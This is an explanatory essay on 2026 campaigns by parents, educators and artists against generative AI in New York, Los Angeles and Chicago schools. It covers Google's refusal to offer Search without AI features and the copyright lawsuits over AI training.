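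Chicago has no moratorium. In August, its school district dropped a plan to put Gemini on high school pupils' accounts after what Action Network describes as an uproar from families. Illinois Families for Public Schools was also asking school board candidates to sign its "Human-Centered Education Pledge", and about half had done so by 18 August, according to Axios (2026). The pledge commits them to support a three-year moratorium. At least 11 signatories won seats in November, Eng found, enough for a bare majority on the new 21-member board. The pledge doesn't guarantee their votes, though, and the district was still using at least one AI-assisted reading programme.

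### Why the rules clashed with Google's terms

Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York in January 2023, but within months both were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Those bans were easy to carry out because ChatGPT was a separate website, so a technician could block its address and leave everything else working.

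By 2026, a district that wanted to ban AI had to remove it from software it wanted to keep. New York told 38 suppliers to remove AI features from their products for younger pupils, according to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's student AI ban*. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, days before term began, it was still unclear which tools the ban covered. Google Search was an obvious problem because, on a plain reading, AI Overviews and AI Mode are both student-facing generative AI.

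The city was asking its suppliers for a product without the AI, in effect AI-free search. Google refused in its announcement of 3 November, and the clarification that evening did not change that.

| District | Its rule for pupils | Effect of Google's terms |
|---|---|---|
| New York, up to eighth grade | No generative AI | Schools must leave Search off |
| New York, high schools | AI only in approved pilots, with a few exceptions | Search with AI is not one of the pilots, so general use would break the rule |
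| Los Angeles | No generative AI on district devices | Schools must leave Search off |
| Chicago | No general ban | Schools may turn Search on, unless the new board adopts a moratorium |

New York could avoid the clash by exempting Search, but that would reach far more pupils than all five pilots combined. The pilots use trained teachers, vetted tools and weekly time limits. It would be strange to limit a mathematics coach to 20 minutes a week and then put AI Mode on every laptop.

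### The three arguments before November

Campaigners had already made two of the three main arguments used at the November protests, about creativity and corporate control, though both later became more prominent.

| Document | Creativity | Librarians | Corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM's petition, December 2025 | AI has a negative effect on "critical thinking, and creativity" | Absent | Companies mine data "for commercial purposes"; the city should use its "purchasing power" |
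| Fairplay's letter, April 2026 | AI impedes "mistake-making, creativity"; contact with people helps children "enrich imagination" | Absent, though AI harms "research skills" | "Tech industry marketing and lobbying" pushes schools to use AI |
| Council letter, June 2026 | "Creativity" is one of several risks | Absent | Industry representatives helped to shape the guidance |

All three documents mention creativity, but almost always in a list with critical thinking and mental health. Fairplay's signatories came closest to an argument when they mentioned making mistakes alongside creativity, and the council members complained that Gemini prompted third graders to use AI when they wrote or drew. Nobody explained how children become inventive or how AI would change that. The artists who joined in June said much more about this.

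Librarians are missing from all of them. The petition's list of better uses for the money spent on educational technology includes childcare, smaller classes and repairs to old buildings, but not librarians. At least one school librarian signed Fairplay's letter, and its notes cite an article on how badly AI search engines credit their sources, so its writers knew about the problem. Librarians were probably left out because the campaign was about chatbots and tutoring programs, which compete with teachers. A librarian's work overlaps much more with a search engine's, and few campaigners were talking about search until November.

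Even then, the organisers left librarians out of the campaign's documents. The Chicago call to protest objects to bots replacing "trained, licensed teachers and counselors", and AIM's invitation, *Tell Google*, doesn't mention librarians either. People who turned up, such as the group Pak saw in New York, brought the librarians' case to the November protests.

The argument about corporate control changed most. The earlier documents described companies advertising, lobbying, collecting data and sitting on advisory councils, all ways of persuading officials who remained free to refuse. By November, officials in the two largest districts had refused, and Google had announced the consequences. Both AIM and the Chicago organisers now wrote of the tech industry "dictating the terms" of children's education. That phrase would have made little sense in April, when New York's own education department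 was introducing teachers to Gemini.

### From a mayor to a company

Until September, the New York campaigners aimed nearly everything they did at people who could give them what they wanted. In April, the parent Kaliris Salas-Ramirez reminded the crowd that the mayor controls the city's schools, so he could tell the department to "slow your horses". Parents could testify before a public panel, win over a majority of the council and quote the mayor's campaign promises back to him.

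Google holds no public meetings where parents can speak before a vote, so the campaigners had to rely on publicity, lawsuits, politicians, sympathetic employees and the threat that districts would leave. Some of this worked faster than lobbying the mayor had. Google clarified its position on Gemini within a day, whereas New York took more than five months to replace its draft guidance. But by early December Google had conceded nothing on AI in Search, which was the campaigners' main concern by then.

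The change of target also gave the campaigners new allies. In November one of them carried a sign quoting Mamdani, whom they had accused in the spring of forcing AI on children. The Four Norms call to protest set educators and families against Big Tech and left out the spring dispute between parents and the people running their schools.

That dispute may return, because New York's moratorium covers only the current school year. A panel of educators, parents, pupils and others, including a technology industry representative, will recommend what should follow. If the city then allows AI search, the principle that schools, not companies, should choose will support turning it on. To oppose that, AIM would have to argue, as it did in April, that the school authorities had chosen badly.

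## How artists' campaigns against AI reached the schools

Artists had been campaigning against AI companies for more than three years before hundreds of them campaigned on behalf of New York's schoolchildren in June 2026. Until then, they had been defending their own work. Companies had trained AI on pictures, books and songs without asking or paying, and the artists expected that AI to compete with them for jobs.

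### Protests over artists' work, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 ArtStation, a portfolio website for illustrators, refused to ban pictures made with AI. Users flooded it with images carrying the hashtag #noai, according to Hague's *Beyond #NoAI* (2025). Hague groups the main arguments against AI under intellectual property and the automation of labour, and the campaigns of the next three years mostly relied on one or both. For example, the illustrator Molly Crabapple helped write a letter urging publishers to restrict AI illustrations because generative AI "sucks the lifeblood" from living artists. Artnet News' *Molly Crabapple Has Posted an Open Letter by 1,000 Cultural Luminaries* describes her supporters as editors, journalists, authors and cartoonists.

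In October 2024 thousands of musicians, actors and writers signed a statement against "the unlicensed use of creative works" to train AI, which they called a threat to their livelihoods. Associated Press' *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) names Thom Yorke and Kazuo Ishiguro among the signers. They objected only to unlicensed use, so their objection did not apply to a company that paid for a license.

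The following year, more than 1,000 authors, booksellers and librarians wrote to the largest American publishers. They asked for pledges, reproduced by the comics news site The Beat, to release no books written with AI tools that "stole from our authors", to replace no staff with AI and to hire only human narrators for audiobooks. The signatories accepted that AI was "here to stay" and could bring real benefits to society. The librarians who signed were defending authors, and none of the pledges concerned how children learn to do research.

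In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), dated 6 July, some teachers listed the piracy of artists' work among the harms of generative AI, alongside exploitative labour and bias. Their main concern was that pupils should learn to act for themselves, but they also treated the artists' complaint as a reason to keep chatbots out of lessons.

### Comic-Con and the picture-book illustrators

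In January 2026 the artist Karla Ortiz drew attention to a rule at San Diego Comic-Con, the best-known American comics convention, that allowed AI images in its art show if exhibitors labelled them and did not sell them. Anyone who had asked the software to imitate a particular artist had to say so on the label. Ortiz and many others saw the rule as an invitation to submit AI art, though the organisers may have meant it as a restriction. She was already suing AI companies over her own pictures, as Smithsonian Magazine noted when she joined a protest against an auction of AI art at Christie's.

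Greg Pak emailed the convention that night and published the email in a blog post the next day. By then the organisers had banned AI images from the show. In *Good news* (Pak, 2026), he calls the earlier rule an insult to every comics creator whose work AI companies have stolen, and he asks the convention to stand up for "the human joy of actually creating".

Only people whose work went into the training data can make the first argument on their own behalf. The second applies equally to a six-year-old drawing with crayons, and it would hold even against an AI trained only on pictures a company had paid for. Some comics publishers adopted that stricter standard later in the year. Graphic Policy reports that AHOY Comics and Summit Comics agreed to use a "100% Human-Made" emblem designed by the writer Matt Kindt. The emblem rules out generative AI whether or not the training data was licensed.

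In Britain, five authors and illustrators of children's books, including Chris Haughton and Benji Davies, launched a campaign called We Are Better Than This. They set out to raise £20,000, and Haughton directed a short film for the campaign, narrated by the actor Miriam Margolyes. The British government had moved away from a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission, but had not ruled one out, according to downthetubes' *Children's Authors, Illustrators, rally against AI*. Although the campaigners made books for children, they were campaigning mainly about artists' rights. Davies said that he and his colleagues "make books that children carry with them for life", but he objected that companies could copy those books without permission or payment, and said the campaign wasn't against technology.

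### Comix Action before the school campaign

Comix Action started in New York in late 2025 and first campaigned on immigration. Pak, one of its founders, introduced it that December as a new group opposed to authoritarianism. Members folded zines (small home-made booklets) and handed out whistles so people could warn their neighbours about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. They also invited the public to a café in Chinatown to decorate grocery bags for isolated elderly people. An email from the group about that event lists Spencer Ackerman, Ben Kahn and Ethan Sacks alongside Pak.

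Its best-known project before the Google dispute was about Liam Conejo Ramos, a five-year-old from Minnesota whom ICE took and held in Texas for 11 days. The group asked artists to draw pictures that might make him feel happy and cared for, and to direct people to funds for immigrant families. Sacks wrote the words for one of the first pictures. In its announcement of the project, Comix Action (2026) says its members aim "to resist fascism", help colleagues in need and keep their neighbours safe, but does not mention AI or schools.

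The group probably came to the school campaign through its members' other activities. Pak had fought Comic-Con over AI in January, and on 16 April he photographed AIM's rally at City Hall (Pak 2026, *Photos from the Rally for an A.I. Moratorium in NYC Schools*). The group already opposed people in power who dictate terms to others, so the November dispute with Google suited it.

### The letter to Mayor Mamdani

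AIM published the artists' letter on Monday 22 June 2026, two days before a City Council hearing on AI and data privacy in schools. It was the last week of the school year, and Kelly Clancy said the timing was meant to press the mayor to act before the summer. *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools* (Farfan, 2026) lists Crabapple, the photographer Nan Goldin and the filmmaker Laurie Simmons among the nearly 500 signatories. By July there were almost a thousand, according to MORE-UFT. The signatories wanted a two-year moratorium on generative AI in all classes, from those for two-year-olds through twelfth grade.

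Goldin told Farfan that AI "steals the work of artists and writers" and that, if adults let it loose on the youngest children, "it will steal their attention and future". She uses "steal" in two senses. A company that copies a photograph without permission may owe the photographer money, but paying the photographer would not restore the time, and perhaps the practice, that a child loses by spending an afternoon with a chatbot.

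The letter also combines claims about artists with claims about children. AIM kept only some of them for *Tell Google*, its November invitation.

| Claim in the June letter | Who is harmed | In AIM's November invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies built AI on stolen creative work | Artists | No |
| Companies want pupils' work and data | Pupils | Yes, personal data |
| Companies want a generation of dependent customers | Pupils and schools | Only in a linked news report |
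| AI harms thinking, mental health and social skills | Pupils | Yes, mainly mental health |
| AI amplifies racial and gender bias | Women and people of colour | No |
| AI raises electricity bills and damages the environment | Everyone | Yes, pollution and warming |

Leaving out the theft claim in November made sense. The parents were asking Google to let schools have Search without AI, and a new setting would not help an illustrator whose pictures Google had already used.

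The claim about customers has some support from the 2020 presentation, in which somebody at Google described winning pupils' loyalty early. The artists went further by calling those customers "dependent". They also wrote that the industry wanted classrooms as a source of "fresh material for its products". That would link the two disputes by putting a ten-year-old's story in the same position as a novelist's book, but the artists gave no example of a company training its AI on the work of New York's pupils.

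The artists argued that AI harms children, writing that numerous studies had documented "reduced cognition". The trials with school pupils support the narrower claim that pupils who let a chatbot do their practice learn less of that lesson. Parents in Providence, Rhode Island, cite a much bigger study in their petition, *Pause Generative A.I. in Providence's Pre-K–8 Classrooms*. In that survey of more than 760,000 students in 91 countries, those who did not use AI did better academically. But struggling students may be more likely to turn to AI, so the survey cannot show whether the AI use or the academic difficulty came first.

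The artists said little about creativity in the letter. They called children "natural-born creatives" and asked Mamdani to protect the city's creative future, but did not explain how AI would make a child less inventive. Clancy and the artist Sylvain Souklaye made that argument in emails to Farfan.

The claim about bias rests partly on reports of racial bias in AI tools that teachers use. The moratorium the artists wanted would have covered those tools, but the city's does not. People who worry about racial inequality also disagree about the policy. Kirkland (2026) argued in November that the moratorium was not protecting Black children.

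The environmental claim is much stronger against the AI industry than against the use of AI in schools. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. If all of New York's roughly 900,000 pupils made ten such requests on each of 180 school days, the requests would use about 390 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 40 American homes. Google's figure leaves out training the model, and pictures and long conversations take more energy, so the true total could be several times higher. It would still be tiny for a school system of that size. The moratorium might do more for the climate by encouraging other cities to resist AI, but that political effect would be hard to measure.

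### Whether any independent study shows a lasting benefit

The artists also wrote that no independent study had demonstrated "a durable benefit" from AI in K-12 classrooms. This claim is more careful than MORE-UFT's assertion in July that no peer-reviewed study proves AI works at all. It allows for Google's tutoring trial in Britain, which was not independent, and the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, which lasted only six weeks.

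However, the sentence is about AI in general, and schools used AI long before chatbots. Cognitive Tutor, which came out of AI research at Carnegie Mellon University, tracks each step of a pupil's algebra and uses it to select the next problem. The research organisation RAND tested a course built around it in a large randomised trial in seven states, funded by the federal education department. The trial found no clear gain in the first year, but in the second, high school pupils taking the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary algebra classes. Most schools would consider a gain measured at the end of a full year of teaching durable, though RAND did not show that it lasted into later years. The course also included a textbook and changes to the teaching, so the software may not account for the whole gain.

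The artists' claim is therefore doubtful for AI as a whole. It is easier to defend for generative AI, the subject of their letter, because chatbots are new and the trials have been short. But the evidence of harm is also short-term, and any requirement that benefits last should apply to harms too. The Turkish mathematics experiment lasted four sessions, and nobody checked a year later whether the pupils were still behind.

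Some defenders of classroom AI exaggerate too. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, by Google's former education evangelist Casap, defends Amira, an AI reading programme used in New Mexico's schools, and opens with the families who rejected measles vaccines. Casap is right that a blanket ban could deprive some children of help with reading. But scientists tested the measles vaccine for decades, and a parent who wants similar evidence for a reading programme is not rejecting settled science.

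### What the courts have made of the theft claim

American law doesn't generally treat copyright infringement as theft. The legal question is usually whether training AI on someone's work is fair use, meaning copying the law allows without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use. He also ruled that the company had no right to keep the more than seven million pirated books it had stored in a "central library".

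Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge has since given the settlement final approval, as Graphic Policy reports. It pays about $3,100 per work, before lawyers' fees, for more than 480,000 works. Some authors thought this too little, and others opted out and sued separately. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, but it did not change Alsup's ruling on training. The artists can fairly cite it as evidence of piracy, but not as proof that all training on copyrighted work is illegal.

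Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in a similar case, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that its AI would hurt their sales. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. Earlier in 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied a competitor's legal summaries to train its own search tool, though that tool did not generate text.

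The case closest to the schools' dispute is a class action that illustrators and writers brought against Google in 2023 over Gemini. In February 2026 the publishers Hachette and Cengage were trying to join it, according to a Publishers Weekly report quoted by Currier (2026). Cengage publishes textbooks, so it could argue that Gemini competes with material it sells for teaching. If the court rules on training, its decision will apply directly to the technology behind AI search, while Alsup's decision applies only by analogy.

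Comics creators also have a stake in the lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the image generator Midjourney, because Disney owns Marvel and Warner owns DC. In May 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which documents to hand over. Disney objects to unpaid use. It had agreed to license characters to OpenAI for its video generator Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company, but the deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora.

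### If companies paid for their training data

If Google bought a licence for every picture and book it used to train Gemini, much of the theft claim would disappear. But a child who asked for a drawing of a horse would still get the same drawing and no more practice at making one. Adobe already offers schools an image generator, Firefly, that it says it trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. A parent worried about imagination has no more reason to welcome Firefly than any other image generator.

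A licence might not satisfy the artists either, because the fee goes to whoever owns the copyright. Marvel generally owns the work its writers and artists do for it. If Disney licensed the *Star Wars* comics that Sacks wrote, it could take the money without asking Sacks.

Watters, in *The Final Boss*, connects the dispute over training with what schools teach by asking how schools that teach children not to plagiarise or steal can justify a technology built on stolen work. That is a fair question for a school considering a company that kept pirated books, and for the teachers' unions that made an agreement with Anthropic in November. The objection is weaker where a court has found the training lawful. Plagiarism also differs from copyright infringement. A pupil who copies a page of Dickens without naming him has plagiarised but has not infringed copyright, and a pupil who hands in a chatbot's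 story is being dishonest even if the company paid every author whose work it used for training. Schools can teach against such dishonesty whatever the courts decide about training.

Pupils in New York have raised a similar question about consistency. In *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026), Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old member of AIM, describes returning to school to find a large AI-generated poster of the school's mascot, a hawk. Hayes and some friends wanted it taken down. The moratorium allows the poster because adults made it. It probably didn't harm anyone's learning, but the school could have asked pupils to draw the hawk, and some might have enjoyed it.

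### The artists' own interest

Artists have more to gain from a ban than most parents do. Schools that use AI pictures need fewer from artists, and New York's schools are a large customer for comics. New York City Public Schools (2024) reports that by May 2024 it had distributed two million copies from its Civics for All series, which it produces with professional creators. Fred Van Lente, who helped to start the series, joined Pak at a zine-folding event in November 2025. Pak had been due to sign comics at the programme's stand at New York Comic Con a month earlier.

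The artists' financial interest is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make them wrong. Google has a far larger financial interest in the outcome, and its researchers' tutoring trial is still worth considering because other people can examine the method and repeat it. The artists' interest matters more when they ask people to rely on their judgement. An illustrator can describe from experience how years of bad drawings led to good ones. But people who became illustrators are unusual, and their memories are a poor guide to how an average class of nine-year-olds would respond to AI. Several of the artists were also speaking as parents. Souklaye said he signed for his daughter, who was about to start preschool.

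Another risk is that the interests of artists and children will diverge. A company could settle with the artists by paying them, and some would reasonably accept. That would resolve their main grievance but leave Gemini on the school laptops. Parents who want AI out of the classroom therefore need an argument that does not depend on the artists remaining unpaid.

### Artists who work with AI

Some artists reject the charge of theft. In a letter in Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), a group of them complain that critics dismiss their art as "stealing" and "data theft". They say that all artists build on earlier work and that they themselves don't want to use AI to copy anyone. They also argue that AI opens art to people who are disabled or who lack money or connections. Creative Commons, which promotes free licences for creative work,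 helped them with the letter and reported that artists who use AI had faced harassment and death threats.

Two of the signatories on this side, Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, also have a commercial interest in AI as co-founders of Runway, which sells AI video tools. The signatories did acknowledge that companies often use technology to exploit artists, and that Congress could not ignore concerns about artists' jobs.

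Established artists may also use AI for small tasks. In October 2026 Art Spiegelman, who wrote *Maus*, disclosed that he had used it to make a sticker for the cover of a new edition of his book about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chiu-Tabet (2026), in *Art Spiegelman used AI for the new edition of 9/11 book*, reported this under the line "Another legend confesses to AI use", which suggests that many people in comics see using AI as something to confess.

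None of these artists was writing about schools, and their experience is hard to apply to children. Many of those who wrote to Congress said they had spent their lives studying traditional media. They could already draw or compose when they took up AI, so they could judge and change what it produced, which an eight-year-old can't do yet. Souklaye has explored AI in his own work, including a satirical performance about technology and consumption, but he still called it "morally corrupted in a school context".
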